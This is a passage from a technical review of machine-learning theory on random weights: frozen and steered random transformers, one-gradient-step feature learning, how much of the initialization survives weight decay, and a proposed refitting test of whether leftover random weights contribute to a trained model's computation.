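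Low dimension alone does not distinguish random networks, since fully trained ones were even more concentrated in a few dimensions on some tasks. An experiment in which frozen networks had to imitate small random transformers gives better evidence. Their error rose sharply as the target network's width grew from 12 to 32. This suggests that a wide random transformer can be steered into acting like a narrow one, but not like one of similar width.

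### Why trained embeddings escape the bounds

A small change to the two-layer network shows why the lower bounds no longer apply. Put a trained matrix E in front of the random hidden weights, so that each unit computes

σ(⟨w, Ex⟩ + b) = σ(⟨Eᵀw, x⟩ + b).

The random vector w stays fixed, but the unit's effective weight vector is now Eᵀw, which depends on the learned matrix E. The features are therefore no longer independent of the target.

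If the target is g(⟨v, x⟩), training could set Ex = ⟨v, x⟩e for some fixed vector e. Each unit would then compute σ(⟨w, e⟩⟨v, x⟩ + b), so every effective weight vector would point along v or −v. The readout would only have to fit a function of one variable, as in the network of Bietti and colleagues, and the number of units needed would no longer grow exponentially with d. Training only the biases or the normalization parameters also steers the random weights, since it changes the features without changing the weights themselves.

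When E. Zhong and Andreas trained a transformer's token embeddings but left the output layer random, the network still reached 100% accuracy on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, modular addition, its test accuracy was 1.2%.

### How far steering goes

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) distinguished random weights that training can steer from those it cannot. In one model, they froze only the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each position draws on the others. Training the rest of the network could still influence the attention pattern by changing the vectors that entered these matrices. In another model, the attention pattern was a fixed random matrix, the same for every input.

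The steerable model reached 97.0% on a lookup task, compared with 100% for full training and 11.2% for the model with a fixed pattern. On Wikipedia text, its loss was 3.07, compared with 2.78 for full training and 3.73 for the fixed pattern. The steerable and fixed-pattern models both had trained feed-forward layers, so their results are less informative about random weights than Zhong and Andreas's. Comparing the two models still shows that random attention weights are much more useful when learned inputs can control them.

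Dong and colleagues also found that fully frozen inner layers stop working well in deeper networks. On ten-digit addition, accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight. They attribute this to rank collapse, in which the vectors for different tokens become more alike with each layer, and suggest that it also explains subspace selection. Their measurements support this explanation for deep networks, since the similarity between token vectors was about 25 times higher with 32 layers than with two. The explanation is less convincing for Zhong and Andreas's two-layer networks, where there was little collapse.

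Random layers also fail to match trained ones on some tasks. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares frozen random layers with frozen layers from a trained language model. On one of three tasks, the random version was still at chance after 50,000 training steps. On the other two, copying and addition, it learned something but did clearly worse than the trained version.

At the other extreme, Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, leave every weight random, including those of the embedding and output layers. Only a soft prompt, a list of n extra vectors placed before the input, depends on the target. They build the prompt from n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) by solving linear equations, so that a single attention layer approximates

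Σᵢ kᵢ(x) yᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ(x), where kᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2h²)).

This is a weighted average of the example values in which nearby examples count most, and h sets how near they must be. With enough examples, the average can approximate any target that satisfies a mild smoothness condition. But if the inputs vary in ten dimensions, halving the squared error can take about 64 times as many prompt vectors, even for a Lipschitz target.

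### A test for claims about random weights

A claim that random weights compute something is easier to judge if we know which parts of the system were chosen with knowledge of the task, and how much information that choice contains. In Hsu and Lai's construction, the prompt is chosen and contains all the example values, while the random layer supplies only a general way of averaging them. In a pruned network, the mask is chosen and can contain at most one bit per original weight.

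The amount of information in the choice can be compared with the log₂(M/N) bits needed to escape the counting bound, often only a few dozen, and with the size of a table listing every answer. If the choice contains enough information to store the whole table, success may be only a lookup.

For addition modulo 199, the full table of answers has 39,601 entries and takes about 300,000 bits to store. Zhong and Andreas trained 203,776 weights for this task. At the 0.41 bits per weight measured in their memorization test, these could store about 84,000 bits, far more than the counting bound requires but too few for the table. The network correctly added pairs of numbers it had not seen in training. Since the embeddings represent each number separately and the output layer is linear, the frozen layers must have combined the two numbers. They did so for most random draws, so the task did not depend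 on a rare set of frozen weights.

The answers in the memorization test were random, so a network could not compute them and had to store them. The frozen network recalled about 107,000 bits, all of which must have been stored in the trained embeddings and output layer.

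## Trained weights as a random start plus a learned change

Pruning and steering keep random weights at their original values. Ordinary training adds a learned change ΔW to the random starting matrix W₀, so the trained matrix is W = W₀ + ΔW. Theory describes both parts, including what each contributes to the features, almost exactly after one or two gradient steps, but less completely after longer training.

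Most of the results share a setup. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the target is a single-index function g(⟨v, x⟩) with mean zero, and the input dimension d, the width N and the number of examples m grow in proportion to one another. Training takes one gradient step on the hidden weights with the readout fixed at its random initial values, then refits the readout to fresh examples by penalized least squares. Without the gradient step, this is a random-feature model, which can fit only the linear part of the target because N and m are far below d².

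### Why the first gradient is close to rank one

At the start, each weight vector wᵢ has a length of about 1, the readout coefficients aᵢ are random numbers of size about 1/√N, and the network's output is close to zero. With step size η, the first step changes the weights of unit i by

Δwᵢ = η aᵢ · (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼ σ′(⟨wᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ.

Let μ be the average of σ′ over standard normal inputs (1/2 for a ReLU), and write σ′ as μ plus a remainder. The μ part of the step is ημaᵢβ, where

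β = (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼ.

Because the vector β is the same for every unit, stacking the μ parts of all N units gives a rank-one matrix whose rows are all multiples of β.

When m is proportional to d, the remainder for a single unit is a noisy vector about as long as μβ. But it points in a different direction for each unit, while the μ parts all lie along β and reinforce one another. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues proved in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) that the spectral norm of the remainder matrix (the most it can stretch a unit vector) is smaller than that of the rank-one part by a factor of about √N, up to logarithms.

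The average of β is g₁v, where g₁ is the coefficient of the target's linear part, so β is a noisy estimate of the target's direction. The cosine of the angle between them is about

g₁ / √(g₁² + (d/m) · E[y²]).

For a ReLU target with its average subtracted, this is 0.65 when m = d and 0.94 when m = 10d. If the target has no linear part, g₁ is zero and β is pure noise.

### Small steps and large steps

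The step moves each weight vector, which starts with length 1, by about η/√N. Ba and colleagues study a small step, with η of order 1, and a large step, with η of order √N. A still larger step would make the change much larger than the starting weights.

With N = d = 10,000, a small step moves each weight vector by about 1% of its length. A random unit vector in 10,000 dimensions also has a component of only about 0.01 along β, so the small step changes that component by about as much as its starting value and leaves the others almost unchanged. A large step, with η = 100, adds a component of about 1, roughly the length of the whole starting vector.

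After a small step, a readout trained on the features can still fit only a linear function of the input. Ba and colleagues prove that, for odd activations, the refitted readout has the same error as if each feature were a multiple of ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ plus independent noise, where wᵢ are the updated weights. This holds after any fixed number of small steps. If σ and g both have a linear part, one small step gives a lower error than the initial random features, but never lower than that of the best linear function of the input. The improvement disappears as N/d grows, because a very wide random-feature model already makes good use of the data.

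A large step can do better. Afterwards, the input to a unit is approximately

κz + ξ,

where z = ⟨v, x⟩, κ is the strength of the unit's learned component, and ξ = ⟨w₀ᵢ, x⟩ comes from its random starting weights w₀ᵢ. For a given x, the value of ξ varies from unit to unit like a standard normal variable. Averaging many units with similar κ cancels this variation and leaves the average of σ(κz + ξ) over ξ, which is a smoothed version of σ applied to the target's direction. The random part determines the amount of smoothing but contributes nothing else to this average.

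Sometimes the smoothed unit can match the target exactly. If σ and g are both the error function erf, an S-shaped curve, then averaging erf(κz + ξ) over ξ gives erf(κz/√3), and κ = √3 reproduces the target. Ba and colleagues prove that the error after refitting the readout is then of order d/m, which is small when there are many examples per input dimension. The best linear fit has a relative error of 8.6%. With m proportional to d, no smooth kernel that depends only on the inner product or distance between inputs can do better, and neither can the network's random or tangent features at initialization.

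They prove a similar but weaker advantage when σ and g are both tanh. For other pairs, their upper bound on the error can exceed the linear limit. They expect that learning a good representation takes more than one step in general.

### The degree rises with the step size

*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies steps between small and large, with step size η of about Nᵅ and α between 0 and 1/2. The learned part of a unit's input is then ημaᵢ⟨β, x⟩. Its size is about N^(α − 1/2), which is small compared with the random part.

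Expanding σ in powers of this small quantity gives terms proportional to ⟨β, x⟩, ⟨β, x⟩² and so on. Every unit contains the same function ⟨β, x⟩ᵏ, multiplied by a coefficient of its own. In a table of N features on m examples, this shared pattern has a total strength of about N^(1 − k(1/2 − α)). The untrained features spread their strength over many directions and reach only about √N in any one of them. The k-th power therefore stands out when

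α > (k − 1)/(2k).

The thresholds are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching 1/2. The table shows the corresponding step sizes for N = 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

| Exponent α | Step size η | Highest power of ⟨β, x⟩ that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 to 32 | 1 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 32 to 100 | 2 |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 100 to 178 | 3 |
| 3/8 to 2/5 | 178 to 251 | 4 |

The limiting error is constant within each range and drops at the boundaries. Moniri and colleagues prove that the trained features give the same limiting errors as the untrained features plus these powers. The untrained features still act as a linear function plus noise, so W₀ contributes the same kind of function as it did before training.

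The simulation used 1,000 examples, 500 units and 300 input dimensions. One target was z plus noise, and the other replaced the noise with a quadratic component of equal mean square. The errors on the two targets fell together until α reached about 1/4, then separated as the network began to fit the quadratic. This requires the target to have a linear part. Without one, β does not point towards v, and the step leaves the limiting error unchanged, however strong the quadratic component is.

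### The exact error after one large step

At η of order √N, the number of relevant powers becomes infinite and the expansion breaks down. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, replace it with a model in which the hidden matrix is a random matrix plus one rank-one term. Let κ now be the input's projection onto the learned direction. If all readout coefficients start out equal, the refitted readout performs exactly as if unit i computed

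p(κ) + q(κ) · ⟨w₀ᵢ, x⟩ + s(κ) · noise,

where p, q and s are functions determined by σ and the strength of the learned term, and the noise is independent for each unit.

The network is nonlinear along the direction it has learned and otherwise resembles a random-feature model. In all other directions it can fit only linear functions, although their slope may depend on κ. If the learned term is zero, p, q and s become constants and the formula describes an ordinary random-feature model.

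Cui and colleagues used a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous to derive an exact formula for the test error. The formula agreed closely with simulations of actual two-layer networks in 2,000 dimensions. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) later proved the formula for a step that uses many more than d examples.

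The formula also shows that after a single step with equal starting coefficients, the readout can build only combinations of p(κ) and κq(κ), so it cannot fit a target outside their span, however many examples it has. If the starting coefficients take k different values, the units receive learned components of k different strengths, and the readout has up to 2k functions to combine. In simulations by Dandi and colleagues with ReLU units and a tanh target, the error dropped considerably when k rose from one to two or four.

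With many different values, each unit's p becomes a random feature of the single variable κ. Random features are efficient in one dimension, as in the network of Bietti and colleagues. The useful variety comes from the random readout coefficients, which the first step copies into ΔW, not from W₀.

Some of the apparent randomness after a step comes from ΔW, because the remainders from the first gradient behave like additional random weights. When σ and g are both erf and N = m = d, the formulas of Cui and colleagues imply that a step that gives each unit a learned component 1.8 times as long as its starting vector also increases the variance of the random-looking part by 61%. Dandi and colleagues prove that this noise becomes negligible when the number of examples in the step grows faster than d^(1+ε), for any ε > 0. The trained matrix is then W₀ plus a rank-one matrix that points exactly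 along v.

*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* describes the same change another way. After a step somewhat below the largest size, the features behave like random features whose weight vectors come from a Gaussian distribution stretched along v. This is equivalent to keeping the original random weights and stretching the inputs along v. Learning therefore has the same effect as giving the data a strong direction that the target uses, and random features need fewer units when the data has such a direction.

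### Two steps and longer training

A second step can add several directions at once. After the first step, whether a unit is on depends slightly on the linear prediction ŷ = ⟨β, x⟩. Expanding σ′ in powers of this prediction shows that the second gradient contains the directions

βₖ = (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼ ŷⱼᵏ xⱼ, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) proves that with a first step of size N^α₁ and a second of size N^α₂, the directions that stand out are those with k up to α₂/(1/2 − α₁). If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, the second step on the same data only adds to the effect of the first.

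The new directions are most useful when both steps use the same examples. β₂ then contains a term in y³x, as in the repeated steps of Lee and colleagues, and this term points along v for the cubic target z³ − 3z. In a simulation with 20,000 units, 14,000 input dimensions and 40,000 examples, one of the two dominant directions in the weights aligned with v when both steps used the same data, but neither did when the second step used fresh data. Reusing examples therefore also helps networks as wide as their input.

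*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that one training step also gives every layer of a deep linear network, which has no nonlinearities, a low-rank change aligned with the target.

For more steps, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) write ΔW in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* as a sum of rank-one terms, one for each example in each step. If the width grows while the number of steps and the batch size stay fixed, ΔW has low rank compared with W₀. Their theory tracks both W₀ and ΔW in nonlinear networks of any depth. It matched the main features of wide convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the random bulk of the weights hardly changed. It did not describe ImageNet classification or language modeling, where the large number of possible outputs caused training to restructure the whole matrix. A random start plus a few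 learned directions is therefore a doubtful model of a language model's weights.

Researchers usually separate the two parts by looking for singular values outside the bulk, the range that a random matrix would produce, but this method is imperfect. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) reports that these outliers can sink back into the bulk during training, and that some overlap with the target no more than expected by chance. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), removing the random-looking bulk lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 6 to 13 points. The drop may occur because the bulk contains learned structure spread too thinly to stand out, or because the network depends on leftover random weights, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

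Training to the minimum of a penalized loss can remove all trace of the starting weights. For two simple kinds of shallow network, *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the learned weights are the target's weights plus Gaussian noise, shrunk towards zero, with the smallest values set exactly to zero. The formula depends on the data and the penalty but not on the starting weights W₀. Weights that look random after training can therefore be sampling noise rather than left over from the initialization.

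### The learned part depends on the random part

The learned change ΔW depends on W₀, so W₀ can't be treated as independent noise added to it. The gradient for each unit contains σ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), which depends on the unit's starting weights. A ReLU unit gets a nonzero gradient only from examples that activate it, and its random starting weights determine which examples those are at first.

After one step on a target with a linear part, the dominant term of the learned change, ημaᵢβ, depends on the readout coefficients and the data but not on W₀. Only the small remainder depends on W₀, so treating the random start and the learned change as independent introduces little error.

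The quadratic target z² − 1 shows how different things can be. For a ReLU unit of length 1 with overlap ρᵢ = ⟨v, wᵢ⟩, the expected first step is

η aᵢ · (√(2/π) ρᵢ v − ρᵢ² wᵢ/√(2π)).

The second term is negligible because ρᵢ is only about 1/√d, so the unit moves along v by about 0.8ηaᵢρᵢ. If aᵢ is positive, the unit moves further towards the side of v it started on. Anyone who knew the readout coefficients could recover every starting overlap from ΔW. W₀ is therefore not a fresh random matrix once ΔW is known, even though it was drawn independently of the target.

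In deeper networks, the random weights of one layer also affect what the other layers learn. The gradient for a weight matrix combines signals from the layers below with error signals from the layers above, and both pass through random weights. Standard random-matrix theory usually assumes that the low-rank part and the noise are independent, so Lauditi and colleagues could not use it and had to track how each learned term depends on W₀ throughout training.

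### How much of the random start survives

Without weight decay, training only adds updates to W₀, so the full starting matrix remains in the sum, although the updates may become much larger or cancel some of it. Decoupled weight decay, which is common in language-model training, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient update. Here λ is the decay parameter. After T steps at a constant learning rate,

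W = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ W₀ + (the updates, each shrunk by the decay since it was made),

where the exponent T is the number of steps. The factor on W₀ is approximately exp(−ηλT). With λ = 0.1 and η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, each step removes 0.003% of the weights, and 100,000 steps reduce W₀ by a factor of e³, to 5% of its starting size.

| Learning rate | Steps | Share of W₀ that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 74% |
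| Falling linearly from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to zero | 100,000 | 22% |
| Constant at 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 5% |
| Constant at 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 0.012% |

If the weights keep their overall size, a residue of 5% accounts for only 0.25% of their mean square. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) applies the same calculation to the updates in large training runs. For the language model OLMo 7B, it finds that the updates from the first 40% of training decay to almost nothing by the end. The starting weights come before every update, so they decay at least as much.

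These percentages count only the direct copy of W₀. The updates depend on W₀, so they can also rebuild parts of it. In the quadratic example, the gradient strengthens the component along v in units with a positive coefficient, while weight decay shrinks the components in directions that the gradient does not change.

In lazy training almost all of W₀ remains, and the small step described above is close to lazy. At N = 10,000, it changes the weights by about 1% of their length, so W₀ still accounts for about 99.99% of their mean square. Ba and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 512 inputs on a target made of two ReLU units, using two scalings. The weight vectors stayed near their starting points under the lazy scaling, but moved far and aligned with the target's units under the other. Both networks reached a training loss below 0.001, so a good fit to the training data does not show how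 much of the random start is left.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the starting weights still affect the trained network's accuracy. The experiment trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from random weights of different sizes, the largest 25 times the smallest. Under stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate and batches of 128, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every version fitted more than 99.5% of its training data. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. Raising the learning rate tenfold and adding a penalty on squared weights reduced the gap to 0.3 percentage points. The paper tracks this forgetting by λ times the sum of the learning rates, the exponent in the calculation above.

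The optimizer Adam reduced the gap to 4.3 points without weight decay, which would have shrunk the starting weights. Training can therefore make the size of those weights nearly irrelevant to accuracy without erasing them. However, the experiment varied only the overall size of the random weights, so it does not show whether the trained networks still relied on the weights' particular values.

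## What the theorems imply about random residue in trained models

The separation theorems suggest an argument that researchers studying a trained network's weights can ignore the leftover random part. Interpretability researchers do not appear to have made this argument, although some treat leftover weights as noise for other reasons. The argument is an inference from the theorems, and each of its premises needs checking against real transformers.

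### The argument

For a single layer of a trained network, the premises are:

1. Initialization fixed the residue without reference to the task.
2. Whatever reads the layer's features is linear.
3. The layer has far fewer features than there are hard functions.
4. The layer's inputs spread over many dimensions.
5. The computation in question is one of the hard functions.

If all five hold, the residue alone does not perform the computation.

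Here "alone" means we set the layer's learned change ΔW to zero, keep the random weights and fit the best readout. The layer is then a random-feature model, so the counting argument applies. The conclusion does not cover functions that the random and learned weights compute together.

### Weights fixed before training

The starting matrix W₀ meets the first premise by definition. But a researcher who has only the final weights must guess which part of them is W₀, and weights can look random for other reasons.

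Weight decay may leave little of W₀ in a trained model. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* calculates that a language model with 124 million parameters still contains some of its starting weights at the end of training. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a decay parameter of 0.1, even the updates from the first 10% of training fade to almost nothing, and the starting weights decay for longer than those updates do.

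Much of a trained network can look random. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measures how closely the two matrices of each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Medium line up. Unrelated random matrices would score 1, and the average over 24 layers is 0.96. Only a few of the 1,024 directions stand out, and the twenty most aligned score near 5. Surviving random weights would produce this pattern, but so would learned weights with no particular alignment between the two matrices.

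Training can also create noise-like weights. An article in the online interpretability journal Transformer Circuits Thread describes "interference weights", which arise when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions then overlap, as do the weights that connect them, and some of the resulting connections are real but serve no purpose. *A tale of three theories* traces other irregular weights to conflicts between overlapping concepts early in training. All these weights depend on the training data, so theorems about random features do not cover them.

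The arrangement of weights can contain information about the task even when the weights look ordinary. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020), shuffling the weights within each layer after 500 or 2,000 training steps left the layer's distribution of values unchanged, but performance fell to no better than that of the original initialization.

Anyone with the initial checkpoint can measure the residue instead of guessing. The multiple of W₀ that best fits the final matrix W is cW₀, where

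c = (sum of Wᵢⱼ · W₀ᵢⱼ) / (sum of W₀ᵢⱼ²).

For an unrelated matrix of 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns with the same overall size, c is typically about 0.0001, so a surviving 1% is easy to detect. The measure also accounts for cancellation, because c is close to zero if the updates have subtracted W₀.

c can understate the traces that the starting weights leave. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) reports that randomly initialized signs persist through training. Weight decay shrinks a weight without changing its sign, so the sign can outlast the starting value. A matrix with random signs and learned sizes resembles a pruned random network more than a random-feature model, because training has adjusted every weight to the task.

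### What reads the features

In a transformer's feed-forward layer, one matrix maps the input to the hidden units, and a second maps the hidden units to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. The second map is linear, so the second premise holds for everything the layer adds to the stream. The layer may have thousands of outputs, but they all lie in the span of the same features, so the same limit applies to each.

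The premise fails for the network as a whole because later layers apply further nonlinear functions to the stream. A random layer can pass on most of the information those layers use. With 4,096 evenly spread inputs and 16,384 random ReLU units, a linear readout captures about 90% of each linear function of the input. This estimate treats the nonlinear part of each unit as independent noise, as in the one-step theory. A later trained layer can then compute a product that the random layer could not.

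An attention layer's output matrix applies a linear map, so random weights there can mix information and pass it on but cannot compute a nonlinear function of it. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) finds that attention-output matrices stay relatively close to random, while query matrices and matrices in later layers differ substantially from random.

### A layer of transformer size

Models with several billion parameters often have layers with about 4,096 inputs and 16,384 hidden units. If the inputs spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, there are about 8.39 million independent quadratic functions. Random features therefore capture at most 0.2% of each on average. The limit depends strongly on how many dimensions the inputs fill:

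| Dimensions filled | Independent quadratics | Most captured on average | Independent cubics | Most captured on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8,390,655 | 0.2% | 11.5 billion | 0.00014% |
| 1,000 | 500,499 | 3.3% | 167 million | 0.01% |
| 100 | 5,049 | no limit | 171,600 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 209 | no limit | 1,520 | no limit |

"No limit" means only that the count rules nothing out. In the 100-dimensional case, though, the approximation above suggests that 16,384 random ReLU units would capture more than 90% of each quadratic.

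The count also applies to gated units, which multiply two projections of the input and are used in many current models. Depth helps only a little. A readout that used the hidden units of 32 random layers at once would have 524,288 features and could capture at most 6.2% of each quadratic in 4,096 dimensions.

A small learned change weakens the third premise much more. It brings in the tangent features, one for each of the layer's 67 million input weights. That is eight times the number of quadratics, so the count no longer rules out any quadratic. The random weights matter here because they determine the tangent features, but the computation also depends on the learned change.

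Selection has a similar effect. There are 512 (2⁹) times as many quadratics as random features, so nine bits of information about the target are enough to remove the limit, and a trained matrix can hold far more than that. The count is therefore strong evidence about a layer with ΔW set to zero, but almost no evidence about random weights that training has selected or steered.

### How many dimensions language-model activations fill

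Measurements of language models give answers from about 20 dimensions to nearly 4,000, partly because researchers measure different things.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) report the highest figures in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The stream's effective rank, which measures how evenly the singular values are distributed, was about 90% of the width, or nearly 3,700. The effective rank of the attention outputs was only about 60% of the width.

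Many other studies use the participation ratio. If λᵢ is the variance of the activations along their i-th principal direction, the ratio is

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains this measure as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. It equals the full width when all variances are equal and 1 when one direction has all the variance.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, used structured sets of prompts to measure the effective dimension of residual-stream variation in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompts called for a one-word answer, the largest differences between them had a single-digit effective dimension. On one set, the variation left after removing the strongest directions had a participation ratio of only 28 to 64. The number of dominant directions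 did not increase with model width. However, small prompt sets lower these figures, because n prompts can differ along at most n − 1 directions.

The lowest dimension estimates for general text come from nonlinear methods. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its neighbors, of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. A curved surface with an intrinsic dimension of 20 can still span thousands of linear dimensions, so the last row of the table does not necessarily apply.

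The fourth premise concerns the layer's inputs, but two other studies measured hidden units instead. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports about 1,000 effective dimensions in the middle layers of a model with two billion parameters. Its measure is based on how evenly activity is spread over individual units, so it can overstate the number of independent directions.

The other study covers 58 language models. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, counted the principal directions needed to reconstruct the hidden activations to an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Qwen2.5-3B needed 61% of the feed-forward width, and an untrained copy needed about 91%. Training clearly changed what these layers produce. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of a layer's own weights, because the untrained layers also received inputs computed with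 untrained weights.

The participation ratio and the effective rank can differ widely for the same activations. If 10 of 4,096 directions have variance 1,000 and the rest have variance 1, the participation ratio is about 20, but the effective rank is about 3,400, or 84% of the width. The effective rank is higher because it uses singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, and these differ much less across directions than variances do.

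The argument depends on which directions the computation uses. Under the earlier rule for uneven inputs, the number of random features needed is on the order of the ratio of the total variance to the variance of the relevant directions, raised to the degree of the function. In the example, a quadratic of two strong directions needs on the order of 200 random features, which a random layer could easily supply, while a quadratic of two weak directions needs on the order of 200 million, about 12 times as many as with evenly spread inputs.

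Language models also use their weak directions. Wang and colleagues had to keep 96.9% of the residual stream's dimensions to recover 99% of the performance lost when the stream was deleted entirely. Guda found that disrupting the large, low-variance part of the stream damaged the models' output.

Real activations therefore resemble both cases. Functions of the few dominant directions behave as they would with 100 dimensions or fewer, and the residue may well include quadratic functions of these directions. Functions of the many weak directions are at least as hard as they would be with 4,096 dimensions. Measurements at the input of a particular layer would be more decisive than these averages, because normalization rescales the stream before it reaches the layer.

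### Which computations are hard

With inputs spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, everything beyond a linear function is hard for the random layer to approximate. But a learned unit can consist mostly of a constant and a linear part. For a ReLU unit without a bias, those parts make up 82% of its mean square, and 16,384 random units would reproduce about 77% of the unit.

Random units are much worse at approximating a unit that responds rarely. For example, a ReLU unit that switches on only when its projection is more than two standard deviations above the mean is active on about 2.3% of Gaussian inputs. Its constant and linear parts make up 10% of its mean square, so the random layer can capture little more than that. The argument is strongest for units that respond to specific and uncommon patterns, which are often the units that interest interpretability researchers most.

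The limit assumes Gaussian inputs, but real activations are not Gaussian, and a rare pattern may lie along a strong direction, where random features do better. The limit is also on approximating the unit's value, and no comparably strong bound applies if later layers need only a yes-or-no answer.

No theorem is needed to show that a network's stored facts come from training. W₀ contains no information about the training data, so if a network can recall a phone number from that data, the number must be in what training changed or selected.

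### Three claims about the residue

The statement that "the random weights matter" can mean three different things:

- **Specific:** the residue's particular values perform part of the task.
- **Generic:** the residue supplies low-degree functions or passes information on, and another random draw would do this equally well.
- **Adapted to:** the other weights have adjusted to the residue's presence, but the network could do without it.

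The theorems are evidence against only the first claim, and only for the residue by itself. They support the generic claim, since enough random features fit low-degree functions well.

Readable activations do not establish the first claim either. Researchers use auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to split activations into interpretable parts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that the parts extracted from transformers with random weights can get interpretability scores surprisingly similar to those from a trained model. This may be because random layers preserve structure already present in the text, which would be an example of the generic claim.

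Replacing the residue with a fresh random draw can break a network even when the first two claims are false, so it is not a direct test of them. Suppose the residue adds an unwanted function r(x) to a layer's output, and the next layer has learned to subtract it. The network then behaves exactly as if r were absent. A fresh draw adds a different function r′, but the next layer still subtracts r, which leaves an error of r′ − r. If r and r′ are uncorrelated and equally large, the error has twice the mean square of r. Deleting the residue also does damage, because the next layer still subtracts r, which leaves an error of −r.

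*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) tests trained layers by resetting them to their initial weights or to newly drawn random ones, without retraining. If performance drops, such a test cannot show whether the network has lost part of its computation or only an adjustment to the old weights.

### The refitting test

Retraining the later layers after replacing the residue helps separate the claims. We replace the measured residue cW₀ with cW₀′, where W₀′ is a fresh draw from the same distribution, and leave the rest of the matrix unchanged. Then we freeze that matrix and everything before it, and retrain the layer's second matrix and the layers after it. We repeat this with the residue deleted, and again with the original residue in place to measure how much retraining helps by itself.

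| After refitting | Specific | Generic | Adapted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random draw | Stays worse | Recovers | Recovers |
| Residue deleted | Stays worse | Stays worse | Recovers |

The refit should target the model's final predictions rather than the layer's original output. That output includes r(x), which a fresh draw usually cannot reproduce, so refitting to it would make the old residue seem indispensable even if the network did not need it.

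Refitting too much of the network biases the test in the opposite direction, because the later layers could learn to do the missing computation themselves. As a control, we replace the whole matrix, including its learned part, with random weights and refit with the same budget. If performance still recovers, the later layers are doing the missing computation and the other results mean little. Refitting only the second matrix is stricter, but it may leave later layers adjusted to the old residue.

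If the network doesn't recover with a fresh draw, the residue may still perform the computation alone, or the learned change may work only with these particular random weights. In Barzilai's network, for example, training turns on certain random features by changing the weights of the same units. To tell which explanation is right, we can delete ΔW, keep W₀ at its original size and refit only the second matrix. The theorems predict that this will fail for a hard function of evenly spread inputs. If it does, the random and learned weights were performing the computation together.

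### Reading a model from its weights

The parameter decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than any other interpretability method to treating the residue as noise. It splits each weight matrix into many rank-one pieces plus a leftover, aiming for only a few pieces to matter on any given input. The method defines the leftover as unnecessary. Because the leftover can be more complicated than any single piece, the method also penalizes its size, to make it less likely to contain computations that affect the output.

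The method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. Removing the leftover raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but this made the model only as good as the original had been after 82.4% of its training.

This is evidence that the leftover in that model does little, but not evidence about W₀. The method defines the leftover by its small effect, not its origin, so the rank-one pieces may contain some of the random start, and the leftover something learned. Because the method measures the effect directly, it is more informative about that model than the counting argument is.

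The same work shows that removing parts that seem unnecessary can combine small effects into a large one. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove parts that the method had marked as unnecessary. The resulting divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, compared with 67.2 when all the weight matrices are set to zero. They do not regard complete robustness as necessary, because a long enough search can exploit random interference in parts that are normally inactive.

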